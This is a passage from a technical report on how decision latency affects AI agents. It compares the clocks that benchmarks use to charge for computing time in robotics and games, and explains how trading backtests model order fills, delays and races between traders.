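If C is longer than Δ, this is greater than zero, and further training does not remove it. The slow QuantConnect strategy described earlier misses about 43 of the 60 slices in every minute, no matter how long it runs. A larger model makes it worse. In a Game Boy simulation running at about 60 frames per second, a sequential agent of Riemer and colleagues acted on every fifth frame with a model of one million parameters, every eighth with ten million and every seventieth with 100 million. The share of frames without a decision rose from 80% to almost 99%.

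The bound assumes the worst case, so not every slow agent loses this much. To prove it, Riemer and colleagues construct an environment with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives none. Any action by the agent leads to the rewarding state, and the default behaviour leads to the other, so the agent loses a reward of 1 with every skipped step. In environments where the default behaviour is good, the agent may lose almost nothing by skipping a step.

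The split also shows which remedies can reduce which loss. Running several computations with staggered start times can bring I down to Δ, so that every step gets its own decision, but each computation still takes as long as before, so the delay term remains. Action chunks also fill the skipped steps, but they increase the learning term, which contains the square root of the number of possible actions. With four actions that factor is 2, while with chunks of five actions there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible chunks and the factor is 32. Longer outputs also take longer to compute, so for large models a longer chunk may not be enough to fill every step.

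Overlapping computations also make the augmented state harder to use. An agent knows its pending actions when the delay comes from a slow network or motor. But when the delay comes from the agent's own computation, a new computation may start before earlier ones have produced the actions for the next few steps. Riemer and colleagues therefore leave pending actions out of their method, and their agents act on an old observation alone.

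Riemer and colleagues give a tighter version of the delay term that ignores random changes that don't affect the best action. For example, leaves blowing about beside a road make the camera image impossible to predict but do not change how the car should steer. Measures of how random an environment is, or how much it changes from frame to frame, can therefore overestimate the loss from delay.

The analysis takes the computing time as given, independent of the situation. Muppidi and colleagues drop this assumption. In their protocol, which includes the one-step and d-step delays as special cases, the agent decides how many steps each computation takes. Whether longer computation helps then depends on the environment. Suppose one model reads the flipping bit correctly only 85% of the time but answers within one step, while another always reads it correctly but needs three steps and holds each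 answer for three. At p = 0.1, the faster model matches the bit 78% of the time and the slower one 71%. At p = 0.01, the bit changes so rarely that the order reverses, with 84% for the faster model and 96% for the slower one. If the environment paused while the models computed, the slower model would win in both cases, with 100% against 85%.

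## Ways to run the clock in a test

As the flipping bit shows, pausing the environment can reverse the ranking of two models. To find such reversals in real agents, a test has to let environment time pass while the agent computes. It can do this in five steps:

1. The test program takes an observation at environment time t and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent computes its action. Meanwhile the program measures the seconds or counts the tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes.
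3. The program converts that measurement into an amount of environment time, Δt.
4. The environment moves from t to t + Δt under the default action.
5. The program applies the new action in the state that the environment has reached by then.

A test's clock is the rule in step 3. The table applies five such rules to a hypothetical decision in which a model computes for 2.51 seconds and writes 96 tokens.

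| Clock | Rule | Time charged | Same charge in a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused clock | no charge | 0 s | yes |
| Wall clock | the measured seconds | 2.51 s | no |
| Frame conversion, 30 frames per second | the measured seconds, rounded up to whole frames | 76 frames, or 2.53 s | no |
| Block-and-replay, steps of 20 ms | the measured seconds plus 20 ms for the robot's control interface, rounded up to whole steps | 2.54 s | no |
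| Token clock, 64 tokens per second | tokens divided by 64 | 1.50 s | yes, if the answer has the same length |

### Scoring an answer against the present

A clear early version of the wall clock comes from computer vision. An object detector marks the cars and pedestrians in a camera image. The usual test compares its answer for each image with the true positions in that same image, however long the detector took. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, instead played street videos at 30 frames per second. At every frame they compared the detector's latest finished answer with the true positions at that moment. Let y_i be the true state at time t_i, ŷ_j the detector's j-th answer and s_j the time at which it finished that answer. The score is then

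L_streaming = L({(y_i, ŷ_φ(t_i))}), where φ(t) is the largest j with s_j < t

L can be any ordinary measure of error, so the method can turn almost any single-image test into a timed one. If a detector needs 700 milliseconds per image, its previous answer stays in use for 21 frames, and each new answer describes the street as it was 0.7 seconds earlier.

One such detector scored 38.0 out of 100 for accuracy in the usual test and 6.2 in the timed one. A detector fast enough to finish within a single frame scored only 6.0 because it was much less accurate. The best detector used alone took 57 milliseconds, nearly two frames, and scored 12.0. Requiring a model to keep up with every frame would have ruled it out. Li and colleagues raised the score to 17.8 by also forecasting where objects would be, and to 20.3 in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors.

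The VOT2017 challenge for object tracking had already tested algorithms at the speed of a video. It sent out 20 frames per second and reused a tracker's last answer whenever the next one was late. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the timed score to the three-dimensional positions of objects around a car.

All these tests use recorded video, which stays the same whatever the detector outputs. But an agent that brakes late changes what happens next, so a test of an agent has to advance the simulator.

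### The wall clock and its conversions

With a wall clock, the environment advances by the agent's actual latency. The result depends on the whole system as it ran that day, including the model, the processors, the network and the provider's queue. It therefore comes closest to what a user with the same set-up would get, but it may not hold for other set-ups.

Many simulators can only move in whole frames, so the test has to convert seconds into frames. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, used the rule

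F = ⌈t_inf × FPS⌉

where t_inf is the measured decision time, FPS is the simulator's frame rate and F is the number of frames to advance. They applied it to HAZARD, a set of simulated fires, floods and storms from which an agent rescues valuable objects, at 30 frames per second. GPT-3.5 needed 2.54 seconds per decision on average, which costs 77 frames, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed 13.05 seconds, which costs 392. In the fire scenes Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved the largest share of the objects' value of all ten agents when the simulator paused, 0.77, and only 0.10 when it did not.

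Rounding up counts every decision as taking at least one frame. That hardly matters for a model that takes seconds, but it treats a robot policy that answers in five milliseconds as if it took 33. *The Speedup Paradox* (2026), a study of how faster inference affects robot policies, rounds to the nearest whole control step in one protocol and uses a finer time resolution in another. With steps of 50 milliseconds, rounding to the nearest step would count a latency of 24 milliseconds as zero and a latency of 26 milliseconds as a full step. No rounding rule captures the irregular host-computer timing that Shin and colleagues found in *Doom*, unless the measured latency already includes it.

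The designer also has to choose what the agent does during the charged time. Zheng and colleagues' agent stands still. In the driving simulation of *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), a car whose software takes longer than one simulation step keeps its previous steering, throttle and brake commands. ReflexBench, the robot benchmark in *Reflex* (2026), offers a synchronous test, in which the robot waits out the charged time before carrying out the new action chunk, and an asynchronous test, in which it continues with earlier actions. Repeating a command can be much better or much worse than pausing, so two tests that charge the same time can give different scores.

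Running the simulator and the agent side by side without the conversion works only if the simulator runs at the speed of the real world. *Urgent Actions Go First* (2026), a study of fast robot control, warns that slow simulation or rendering can give extra time to a policy that computes while the robot moves. For example, if the simulator needs 100 milliseconds to produce 20 milliseconds of motion, the policy gets five times as long to compute as it would on a real robot. To correct for this, *Reflex* measures a policy's latency in the real world and converts it into a simulated delay using the simulator's real-time factor, which is its speed relative to real time.

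### Block-and-replay in RoboClock

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboClock*, keep the simulator's own computing time off the clock altogether. Their method, block-and-replay, has the following order:

1. The program saves the state of the simulated world at the moment of the observation, t_obs, and stops the physics.
2. The policy receives the observation and computes an action chunk. The program measures the latency L from the arrival of the observation to the finished chunk, which leaves out simulation and rendering.
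3. The program restores the saved state and runs the physics for L + δ under the commands that the robot already had. The constant δ is the 20-millisecond delay of the control interface.
4. The new chunk takes effect, and the robot carries out N actions at a rate of f per second before the next observation.

In symbols,

t_act = t_obs + L + δ, rounded up to the next control step of 20 ms

t_next = t_act + N / f

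Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, needed 4.59 seconds per query on average. If it observes the scene at 10 seconds, its action takes effect at 14.62 seconds, however long the simulator took to render the image. In one task, a fault warning lights up at a random moment and the robot has to press the emergency stop within three seconds. A model that takes 4.6 seconds to answer after seeing the warning fails, whatever its answer. It could still succeed by planning ahead, because the interface for language models lets them prepare a motion that starts when part of the camera image changes.

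The benchmark has 60 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. In 19 of them the robot has to act within a window, such as lifting a film reel out of its bath after 12 to 16 seconds. Another 24 require a quick response to an event, and 17 require a minimum rate of work. To check that the tasks are feasible, Zhao and colleagues ran a scripted controller that reads the simulator's internal state. It met all requirements in 99.2% of runs, and people operating the robot remotely did so in 96%. The time limits are partly a matter of choice, since the designers took the easiest limit from a documented real-world time in only eight of the 42 tasks with a time limit and derived the rest from the speed of the scripted controller.

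Each model attempted every task ten times at the easiest level. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot reached the physical goal, and the percentage in which it also met the time requirements, first with the simulator paused during computation and then with latency counted. The first four models are robot policies that the team trained further on demonstrations of 45 of the tasks. Two are VLAs and two are world-action models, which predict future video along with the robot's actions. The other four are general language models that control the robot through tools.

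| Model | Type | Goal reached | On time, paused | On time, latency charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 12.8 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| OpenWAM-α | world-action model | 14.8 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| InternW0-Δ | world-action model | 12.3 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | language model | 24.5 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | language model | 22.8 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | language model | 21.8 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
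| Claude Opus 5.5 | language model | 16.5 | 13.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked first when the simulator paused while the models computed, but it fell behind both VLAs when latency counted. The VLAs' performance dropped least because they needed 4.2 and 9.3 milliseconds of computing per 40-millisecond action step, while OpenWAM-α needed 51. Among the language models, Gemini 4 Argon's performance dropped least, partly because its successful attempts took a median of three model calls, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. Once latency counted, no model completed any task with a required rate of work.

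Scores measured on a wall clock also depend on how fast the provider serves the model. Gemini 4 Argon scored 8.2% when Google Cloud served it at 36 tokens per second and 1.0% at 22 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra, on Microsoft Azure, scored 3.0% at 26 tokens per second and 0.8% at 18. The near tie between Gemini and π0.5 in the table would therefore not have held at a slower serving speed. Gemini's score with latency counted also fell from 8.2% at the easiest difficulty level to 3.3% and 1.5% at the harder ones. Because those runs took place at different times, serving speed may have differed between them, and Zhao and colleagues treat the decline as indicative only.

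To separate decoding speed from everything else, the team replaced the measured latency with a calculated one:

L̂ = N_out / r

Here N_out is the number of tokens the model wrote and r is an assumed speed in tokens per second. As r rose from 35 to 3,000, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, with little gain beyond about 1,000. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stayed near zero at every speed, so faster hardware would not fix its poor performance.

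Some of the failures have nothing to do with latency. The team trained a version of π0.5 on demonstrations in which the film reel stays in its bath for 12 seconds. With no latency counted, it succeeded in six of ten attempts. When the instruction said 15 seconds, it failed every time because it still lifted the reel at almost the same moment, about three seconds early. It had learned the timing of the demonstrations instead of learning to follow the instructed time.

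Zhao and colleagues also tried six language models on a real robot arm, where the clock cannot be paused. Gemini 4 Argon completed 11.7% of attempts within the requirements and GPT-6 Astra 10.0%, the same order as in the simulation. The other four completed none. This is weak support for the simulated ranking, because there were only six tasks and four models tied at zero, and the percentages do not carry over between the simulation and the arm.

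### The token clock

A test on a token clock charges for the length of the model's answer instead of the time it took. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, introduced this approach to tests of language-model agents with their Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which contains three simple games. A language model writes its tokens one after another at a nearly constant speed, so the time for a long answer is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. In terms of the step loop at the start of this report, only line 3 changes:

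```
3      action = policy(observation, limit=8000 tokens) or default_action
```

The model has a token limit for each step, ranging from 32,000 down to 4,000. If it has not produced an action within the limit, the game advances with the default action. In Freeway and Snake the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in the cooking game Overcooked the player stands idle.

Wen and colleagues checked token counts against the actual running time of DeepSeek's models. A straight line fitted the data almost perfectly (R² = 0.9986), with 0.0473 seconds per token plus a constant of 334.55 seconds. But the check covers very long answers. At that speed, a step of 8,000 tokens lasts about six minutes, much longer than a step in the games people play. For short answers, the time before the first token matters more. Zhao and colleagues measured 0.32 seconds for Qwen3.8-27B, which then wrote 274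 tokens per second. A 64-token answer would take 0.23 seconds to write, so a clock that counts only tokens would miss more than half of the total time.

*Realtime-Bench* applies a token clock to websites and games with a much shorter interval. The delay before an action takes effect is

Δt = n / (B · f)

where n is the number of tokens the model generates before it commits to the action, B is the number of tokens that correspond to one observation interval, and f is the number of observations per simulated second. The main experiments use B = 64 and f = 1, so 64 tokens cost one simulated second. Suppose a model receives a screenshot at second 10 and writes 160 tokens. The environment advances by 160 / 64 = 2.5 seconds, the click takes effect at second 12.5, and the model never sees the screenshot from second 11.

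The exchange rate B can make the token clock stricter or more lenient than the wall clock. In the board game Gomoku, with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens for its first move. This took 12.52 seconds on the wall clock, slightly over the limit. On the token clock, the same answer would count as 23.5 seconds, and only an answer of at most 640 tokens would arrive in time. The choice of B can also change the results considerably. Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort solved 24% of the tasks at B = 64 and 58% at B = 128.

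A major advantage of the token clock is that the same answer takes the same simulated time on any machine. The network and the provider's load no longer affect the timing, though two runs can still differ because a model may write a longer answer the second time. *Realtime-Bench* also updates its animations on a fixed grid of 60 steps per simulated second, so when an action occurs does not change the number of updates.

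Counting tokens has its own distortions. Each token advances the clock by the same amount whether a small model or a huge one wrote it, although the huge one usually takes longer. Models also split text into tokens differently, and Wen and colleagues warn that this may make comparisons between models unfair. They use their clock to compare ways of organising an agent around the same family of models. The clock also ignores the tokens a model reads, so a long history of screenshots adds no time.

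The token count also depends on what the provider reports, since much of a model's reasoning may be hidden from the user. *Realtime-Bench* counts the reasoning and output tokens that the provider reports, but leaves out the audio that one of Google's speech models generates. It cannot test two "decision models", which return a structured choice instead of text, because they report no token counts.

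Models built for low latency look worse on the token clock. At high reasoning effort, GPT-Realtime-2 ranked third of six models on the wall clock but fifth on the token clock. *Realtime-Bench* attributes such drops to serving speed, which the token clock does not count. The token clock is useful for comparing how efficiently models think, but someone choosing a model for live use would also want to know its speed.

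### The case for pausing

A paused clock is still accurate for some tasks besides board games. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), which trains language models for changing environments, points out that an environment that waits also suits coding and most computer use.

Where the world does change, comparing a paused test with a wall-clock test separates poor decisions from late ones. In *Realtime-Bench*, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 42% to 58% on the paused clock but lowered it from 16% to 8% on the wall clock. Together, these results show that the model's choices improved but came too late. The wall-clock drop alone could be mistaken for worse choices. A faster server would help with lateness but not with poor choices.

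A score from a paused test does not depend on the computer's speed, so another laboratory can reproduce it on different processors, and any remaining variation comes from the model or the simulator. Paper trading runs in real time on a live market, so nobody can repeat a test under the same market conditions.

A score from a paused test does not reflect how long the agent takes. *RTNav* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects in simulated homes, points out this problem in the standard protocol of the Habitat simulator. Zhao and colleagues add that a paused world lets an agent make up for mistakes with repeated attempts and calls that a real situation would not allow. They cite a robot agent that succeeded in 83.5% of the tasks in LIBERO, a common robot benchmark, but took a median of 13.8 minutes per attempt.

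### What a test report should state

Dong and colleagues, in their survey of embodied agents, recommend that evaluations report four things.

- **Whether the simulator pauses while the model computes.** Without this, a reader cannot tell whether the score includes any cost for time.
- **The latency per decision and per episode.** The second figure can be surprising. On the robot benchmark RoboDojo, the survey reports, 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation.
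- **The age of the observation behind each action, from its capture until the action takes effect.** This is the action age.
- **Results with the world running throughout the computation.**

For a wall clock, Zhao and colleagues recommend naming the provider and the serving speed. If the model runs on the tester's own hardware, the type of processor serves the same purpose. For a token clock, readers need to know the exchange rate and which kinds of tokens count. The description of either clock should also include the default action and the rounding rule.

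Success alone may also be too narrow a measure when the world keeps running. Dong and colleagues cite RT-Safe, a test in which robots completed about as many tasks with the world running as with it paused (94.1% against 91.3%) but collided 12.3 times as often. The share of tasks they completed without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

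## How a backtest fills orders, and what delay costs a trader

A running game carries out a late button press as soon as it arrives, while a market may carry out a late order at a different price, carry out only part of it, or leave it waiting all day. A backtest therefore needs a fill model as well as a clock. A fill is the execution of all or part of an order, and a fill model is a rule for when an order fills and at what price. The simplest fill models leave out most of the cost of delay.

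### The order book

An exchange keeps the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet in an order book. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, give an example for one stock, of which these are the top three rows:

| Shares wanted | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
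| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |

The best bid is the highest price a buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller accepts. The gap between them is the spread, here 61 cents, and the point halfway between them is the mid price.

A market order trades at once at the best prices available. One for 300 shares takes 200 at $585.94 and 100 at $585.98, which averages about 32 cents above the mid price. A limit order accepts only a fixed price or better, and it waits in the book if nobody on the other side offers that price. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, at the same price, the earliest first. A new limit order to buy at $585.33 therefore waits behind the 18 shares already bid at that price.

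An order that waits gets a better price and usually a lower fee than one that trades at once, but it may never fill. *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question* (Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best fees on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A trader pays 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the order's value if it trades at once, and receives 0.5 basis points if a waiting order fills. The trader also pays the higher fee on a limit order that trades at once because its price matches the other side of the book when it arrives.

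### Deciding and filling at the same price

The simplest backtest uses one price per day:

```
1  signal = strategy(close[today])
2  if signal == "buy":
3      buy at close[today]
```

The closing price is known only after the day's trading ends, so a live order cannot be based on that price, as in line 1, and also trade at it, as in line 3. The same flaw appears in minute-by-minute data when a strategy reads the last price of a minute and buys at that price.

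A tester can remove the flaw by putting time between the decision and the fill. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for language models that manage portfolios, finalizes each decision before the market opens and sends the orders at the open, so even a slow model has time to finish.

The fill price is also too favourable. Balch and colleagues point out that simple backtests fill orders at the mid price or the last traded price, although a real buyer who trades at once pays the ask. If a stock has a bid of $40.00 and an ask of $40.01, filling at the mid price saves half a cent per share on each purchase and each sale, or 2.5 basis points for the pair. For a strategy that buys and sells its whole position once a day, this adds about 6% a year that it would not earn live.

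### Data delay, order delay and cancel delay

Once the backtest fills orders from the order book, the tester can add the delays. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (Maciejewski, 2026) describes kaspar-hft, an open-source trading system and simulator with three separate delay settings.

**Data delay** is the time between a change in the order book and the strategy seeing it. A backtest that omits this delay lets the strategy react to prices it could not yet have seen.

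**Order delay** is the time before a new order reaches the exchange. The market can move in either direction during that time. Ma, Saggese and Smith (2025), in *The effect of latency on optimal order execution policy*, model the price as a random walk and calculate how often a limit order that should have waited trades on arrival instead. For an order to sell at a distance y above the bid, the probability is

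P = Φ(−y / (σ√ℓ))

where ℓ is the delay, σ is the volatility per square root of a second, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The square root appears because the typical move of a random walk grows with the square root of time. If the $40 stock has a daily volatility of 1.5%, or 60 cents, over the 23,400 seconds of a US trading day, σ is 60/√23,400, or about 0.39 cents. An order to sell one cent above the bid then trades on arrival in 0.5% of cases after a delay of one second, and in 21% after ten seconds.

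If the price falls during the delay, the sell order arrives too far above the market and may never fill. Ma and colleagues show that this is costly for someone who has to sell, because an unfilled order means the price has probably fallen. The seller then has to accept a lower price.

**Cancel delay** is the time between a trader's request to cancel an order and the exchange's withdrawal of it. Suppose a trader is waiting to buy at $40.00 when bad news makes the stock worth $39.90. Until the cancellation arrives, anyone can still sell to that trader at $40.00. A backtest with instant cancellation leaves out these losing trades.

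Maciejewski measured the combined effect of all three delays using a year of recorded trading in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on the American stock index. In each window of at least ten minutes, the algorithm had to buy 100 contracts and sell 100. One version copied a fraction of other traders' new limit orders at the same price and withdrew each copy when the original ended. The other sent orders meant to trade at once at the price of a trade it had just seen. The cost is the average distance in ticks from the mid price at the start of the window. A tick is the smallest price step, worth $12.50 per contract.

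| Delay on data, orders and cancellations | Cost with waiting orders | Cost with immediate orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.097 ticks | 0.087 ticks |
| 0.5 ms | 0.121 | 0.176 |
| 1 ms | 0.132 | 0.211 |
| 2.5 ms | 0.141 | 0.240 |
| 5 ms | 0.150 | 0.296 |

Without delay, the two versions cost about the same. At half a millisecond of delay, the version with immediate orders was already clearly more expensive, and at five milliseconds it cost twice as much. A backtest without delay would therefore give a trader no reason to prefer either version.

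Delay also changed how the version with waiting orders traded, although its rules stayed the same. Without delay, 1.1% of its contracts traded on arrival. With a five-millisecond delay, 27.3% did, because the market had moved by the time the orders reached it.

### Queue position and partial fills

A limit order at the best price has to wait behind the orders already there. Many data feeds show only the total number of shares at each price, so the tester has to estimate how many are ahead of the order. *Order Fill*, from the documentation of the open-source backtester HftBacktest, describes several rules for this. Suppose 500 shares are ahead of an order to buy 250, and others are behind it. Then the total falls by 200 shares without a trade, because their owners cancelled. The most cautious rule assumes all the cancelled shares were behind the order, so 500 are still ahead. Another rule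 spreads cancellations over the queue according to a probability formula, which might place 100 of them ahead and leave 400. If someone now sells 500 shares at that price, the order gets nothing under the cautious rule and 100 shares under the other.

The 100 shares are a partial fill. HftBacktest's default setting has no partial fills. It fills a whole order as soon as the order is at the front of the queue and a trade happens at its price. It also fills a market order of any size at the best price, so the order for 300 shares in the example book would fill completely at $585.94, although only 200 shares were on offer. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) used a learned simulator of the order book to study what share of an order fills. The order's distance from the best price mattered most, followed by its time in the book and then its size.

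Kaspar-hft avoids some of the guessing because its data lists every order individually. It places a simulated order behind those already waiting and fills it when a later recorded trade reaches an order further back in the queue, since that trade would have reached the simulated order first.

The best way to check such rules is to place real orders. Albers and colleagues sent 232,897 orders of the smallest allowed size to Binance's Bitcoin market during one week in 2024, always at the best price and without using any trading signal. They cancelled an order only when the price had moved away from it, and about 55% filled. The fill rate was as low as 30% when the queue on the order's side was long and the queue on the other side was short, and above 90% when the reverse was true.

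In the same experiment, Albers and colleagues found that the orders most likely to fill tended to have the worst returns afterwards. If the price drops below a waiting buy order, the order always fills, and the buyer owns something that has just lost value. If the price rises first, the order often stays unfilled and the buyer misses the gain. A backtest that filled a random 55% of orders would therefore match the share of fills and still overstate the profit.

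These choices can greatly change the result of a backtest. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested weekly trading of the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether over five years. The return was 96.5% with ideal execution and 13.6% with realistic execution and risk controls. The realistic version also rejected 62 orders, so an unknown part of that gap comes from the risk controls.

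### The market's reaction

In a backtest on replayed data, the recorded traders can't react to what the strategy does, whichever fill model is used. HftBacktest's documentation therefore asks users to assume that their orders are too small to move the market and to check the results with live trading.

Balch and colleagues compared replay with an interactive simulation, in which other simulated traders can respond. In the replay, they placed market orders for twice the number of shares available at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded orders kept arriving unchanged. In the interactive market, 100 simple trading programs placed orders partly at random. The researchers ran each simulated market twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without, so any difference came from that order. After the large order,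 the price settled at a new level.

That agrees better with existing models of how large orders move prices, but Balch and colleagues do not conclude that the interactive simulation is more realistic overall. Nobody can check by running a real market twice, with and without an order, and an interactive simulation is only as realistic as its artificial traders.

*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) uses real data to make the artificial market more lifelike. Its simulator describes the book by its spread and by the imbalance between the shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. It draws the next event, such as a new order, a cancellation or a trade, according to how often each occurred in that state over two years in four American stocks. The user's own orders enter the same book and change its state.

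That alone does not reproduce how prices behave after a large order, when part of the price change usually reverses. Noble and colleagues therefore add a memory of recent trades:

φ(t) = Σₖ (1 + (t − tₖ)/50)^(−3/2) · εₖ · √Vₖ

Here tₖ is the time of trade k in seconds, Vₖ is its size, and εₖ is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. Each trade counts for less as it ages. When φ is positive, there has been more buying than selling, and the simulator makes sales more likely. The team set the strength of this effect by matching a theoretical curve, so the simulated reaction is plausible but does not come from measurements of real large orders.

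Noble and colleagues then tested a strategy with a useful forecast of the price. When its trades did not affect φ, its profit kept rising as they let it hold more shares. When its trades did affect φ, profit levelled off or fell beyond a certain position size, because the strategy's own buying used up the gain it had forecast. A developer who tuned the position size on replayed data would choose one that is too large.

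### The cost of a short delay

In *The Cost of Latency in High-Frequency Trading*, Moallemi and Sağlam (2013) calculate what delay alone costs a trader who makes the best possible decisions. The trader has to sell one share within a few seconds. Buyers arrive at random, and each will pay up to one spread above the bid to trade immediately.

Without delay, the seller's best plan is to keep a limit order exactly one spread above the bid and move it whenever the bid moves. A seller who instead sells immediately at the bid gives up an expected gain called the cost of immediacy. With delay, the order's price is based on an old bid. If the bid has since fallen, which happens half the time, the price is too high and the next buyer ignores the order. The seller therefore does better by asking for a little less.

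Moallemi and Sağlam derive the resulting loss as a share of the cost of immediacy, for short delays:

latency cost ≈ (σ√Δt / δ) · √( log( δ² / (2πσ²Δt) ) )

Here Δt is the delay, σ the volatility and δ the spread. The term σ√Δt is the typical price move during the delay, and the square root of the logarithm is roughly the number of such moves by which the seller lowers the price. Dividing by δ turns this into a share of the spread. For the $40 stock with a one-cent spread, the formula gives:

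| Delay | Typical price move | Latency cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.012 cents | 3% |
| 10 ms | 0.039 cents | 8% |
| 100 ms | 0.12 cents | 19% |
| 500 ms | 0.28 cents | 24% |

The first milliseconds of delay cost the most, so cutting a delay from 10 milliseconds to 1 saves about as much as cutting it from 500 to 100. The amounts per share are small, because the cost of immediacy is at most one spread, and 24% of that is at most a quarter of a cent, or 0.6 basis points of the stock's price. This matters much more to a firm that trades millions of shares a day than to one that trades once a week.

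Moallemi and Sağlam compared the formula with an exact numerical solution for Goldman Sachs shares on one day in 2010, and the two agreed closely for delays up to half a second. The cost fell from about 20% of the spread at 500 milliseconds to about 5% at 5 milliseconds. They also applied the formula to New York Stock Exchange shares between 1995 and 2005, and found that the median cost of a half-second delay rose from about 5% to about 14%. Spreads had narrowed, so the same price move was a larger share of the spread.

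The model counts only the cost of trading on old information. It leaves out lost queue position and rivals' actions, and it does not apply to delays of several seconds. For the $40 stock, the formula peaks at 24% near 0.38 seconds and then declines, although a longer delay cannot actually cost less. Above about one second, the logarithm is negative and the formula is undefined. The figure for 500 milliseconds is slightly past the peak, so it is a rough estimate.

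### Noise and fading signals

For longer delays, the typical price move σ√Δt is still useful. If an agent places its order 187 seconds after reading the market data, the typical move in that time is about 5 cents, or 13 basis points, which is more than five times the spread.

This is the size of the move, and the average cost can still be zero. If the price moves at random and independently of the agent's decision, a late buyer pays 5 cents too much about as often as 5 cents too little. The delay then makes each result less certain without changing the expected profit. The added noise also makes a real cost hard to detect. With noise of 13 basis points per trade, a tester needs about 700 trades before an average loss of one basis point reaches two standard errors. Over a few dozen trades, the late agent may well look better than its backtest. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026), 10 of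 14 trading methods earned more in paper trading, with simulated money on live prices, than in a backtest of the same period.

Delay lowers the expected profit when the agent's signal fades. Suppose a signal correctly predicts a rise of 10 basis points, and half of the remaining rise happens in each period of length h. After a delay of D, the agent has missed

10 · (1 − 2^(−D/h)) basis points

If h is one minute, an agent that is 187 seconds late misses 8.8 of the 10 basis points, and the rest may not cover the spread and fees. If h is a full trading day, the same delay misses only 0.06 basis points. A developer therefore has to measure how quickly the signal fades before deciding how fast the agent needs to be.

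Maciejewski tested this by running the algorithm that copies waiting orders with a 30-second delay on all three paths. The cost almost quadrupled, from 0.095 to 0.367 ticks per contract. The original orders carried information about where to trade, and much of it was out of date half a minute later. Part of the increase may come from the change in trading style, since many of the late orders traded on arrival instead of waiting.

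### Races between traders

A signal fades fastest when other traders can see it too. For example, if the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, offers on related shares elsewhere are briefly out of date. Some traders race to accept those offers before the traders who posted them can cancel them.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange using nine weeks of 2015 messages between traders and the exchange, including orders and cancellations that arrived too late. Ordinary order-book data omits those failed messages, so it records the winner's action but doesn't show that others were competing.

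For shares in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, there was about one race per minute per stock. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about half a tick, or £2. A backtest on ordinary data would let a strategy win these races at any speed, because the data includes the offer but not other traders' attempts to take it.

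Noble and colleagues add a simple correction to their simulator: an order fails if the next market event follows within the fastest possible reaction time. In the four stocks they studied, that is about 29 millionths of a second, the time for a message to leave the exchange and an order to come back. About a quarter of events follow the previous one sooner than that, so they cannot be reactions to it, and some of them are rival responses to the same signal. Noble and colleagues note that the chance of a fill should also fall as the signal gets stronger, since a strong signal attracts more rivals. Only a firm with records of its own missed orders could measure by how much.

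In such a race, a trader's speed relative to its rivals matters more than its absolute speed. Byrd, Hybinette and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies*, simulated 600 trading days with 1,000 background traders and ten competitors that all followed the same strategy: they bought when most of the shares waiting near the spread were in buy orders, and sold when most were in sell orders. Their delays to the exchange ranged randomly from 333 billionths of a second to 13 milliseconds.

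The fastest competitor earned an average of $2,681 a day, while the second-fastest lost $3,297 and the slowest lost $24,474. The fastest did well even on days when it was far from the exchange, and the second and third did poorly even when they were close to it. In a separate experiment, once a trader was faster than its closest rival, moving closer to the exchange did not increase its profit.

The size of the losses depends on the simulation, where every competitor keeps trading the same losing strategy all day, although a real firm would stop. The ranking matters more for an agent that needs seconds to decide. Cutting its delay from four seconds to two does not help it win a race that others finish in microseconds, but may help it use a signal that fades over a minute.

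## Backtests compared with paper trading and live trading

The cost of a delay varies between trading systems, so a developer has to measure it for each one. The most direct way is to run the same system over the same weeks in a backtest, in paper trading and with real money.

### One market period, three kinds of test

*Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* reports such a comparison for ten large cryptocurrencies. The researchers started with 32 methods. Of these, 24 were machine-learning models that forecast returns from price and volume data, and two were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Three more used a language model to choose trades, and the last three were agents that add components such as a memory of past decisions. Every order traded at once instead of waiting in the order book, and the backtest charged the exchange's own fees. The test had three stages:

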